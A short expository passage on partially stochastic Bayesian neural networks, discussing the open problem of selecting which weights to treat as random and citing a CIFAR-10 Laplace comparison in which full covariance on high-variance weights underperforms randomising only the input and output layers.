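Nobody yet has a reliable rule for choosing which weights to make random. *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity* (2026) calls this a relatively new task in model selection, and notes that the closest earlier methods train a full network first and then use its point estimate to choose the weights. More elaborate selection does not always help. In the CIFAR-10 Laplace test by Sharma and colleagues, giving a full covariance matrix to the weights with the largest estimated posterior variance did worse than making the input and output layers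 random.
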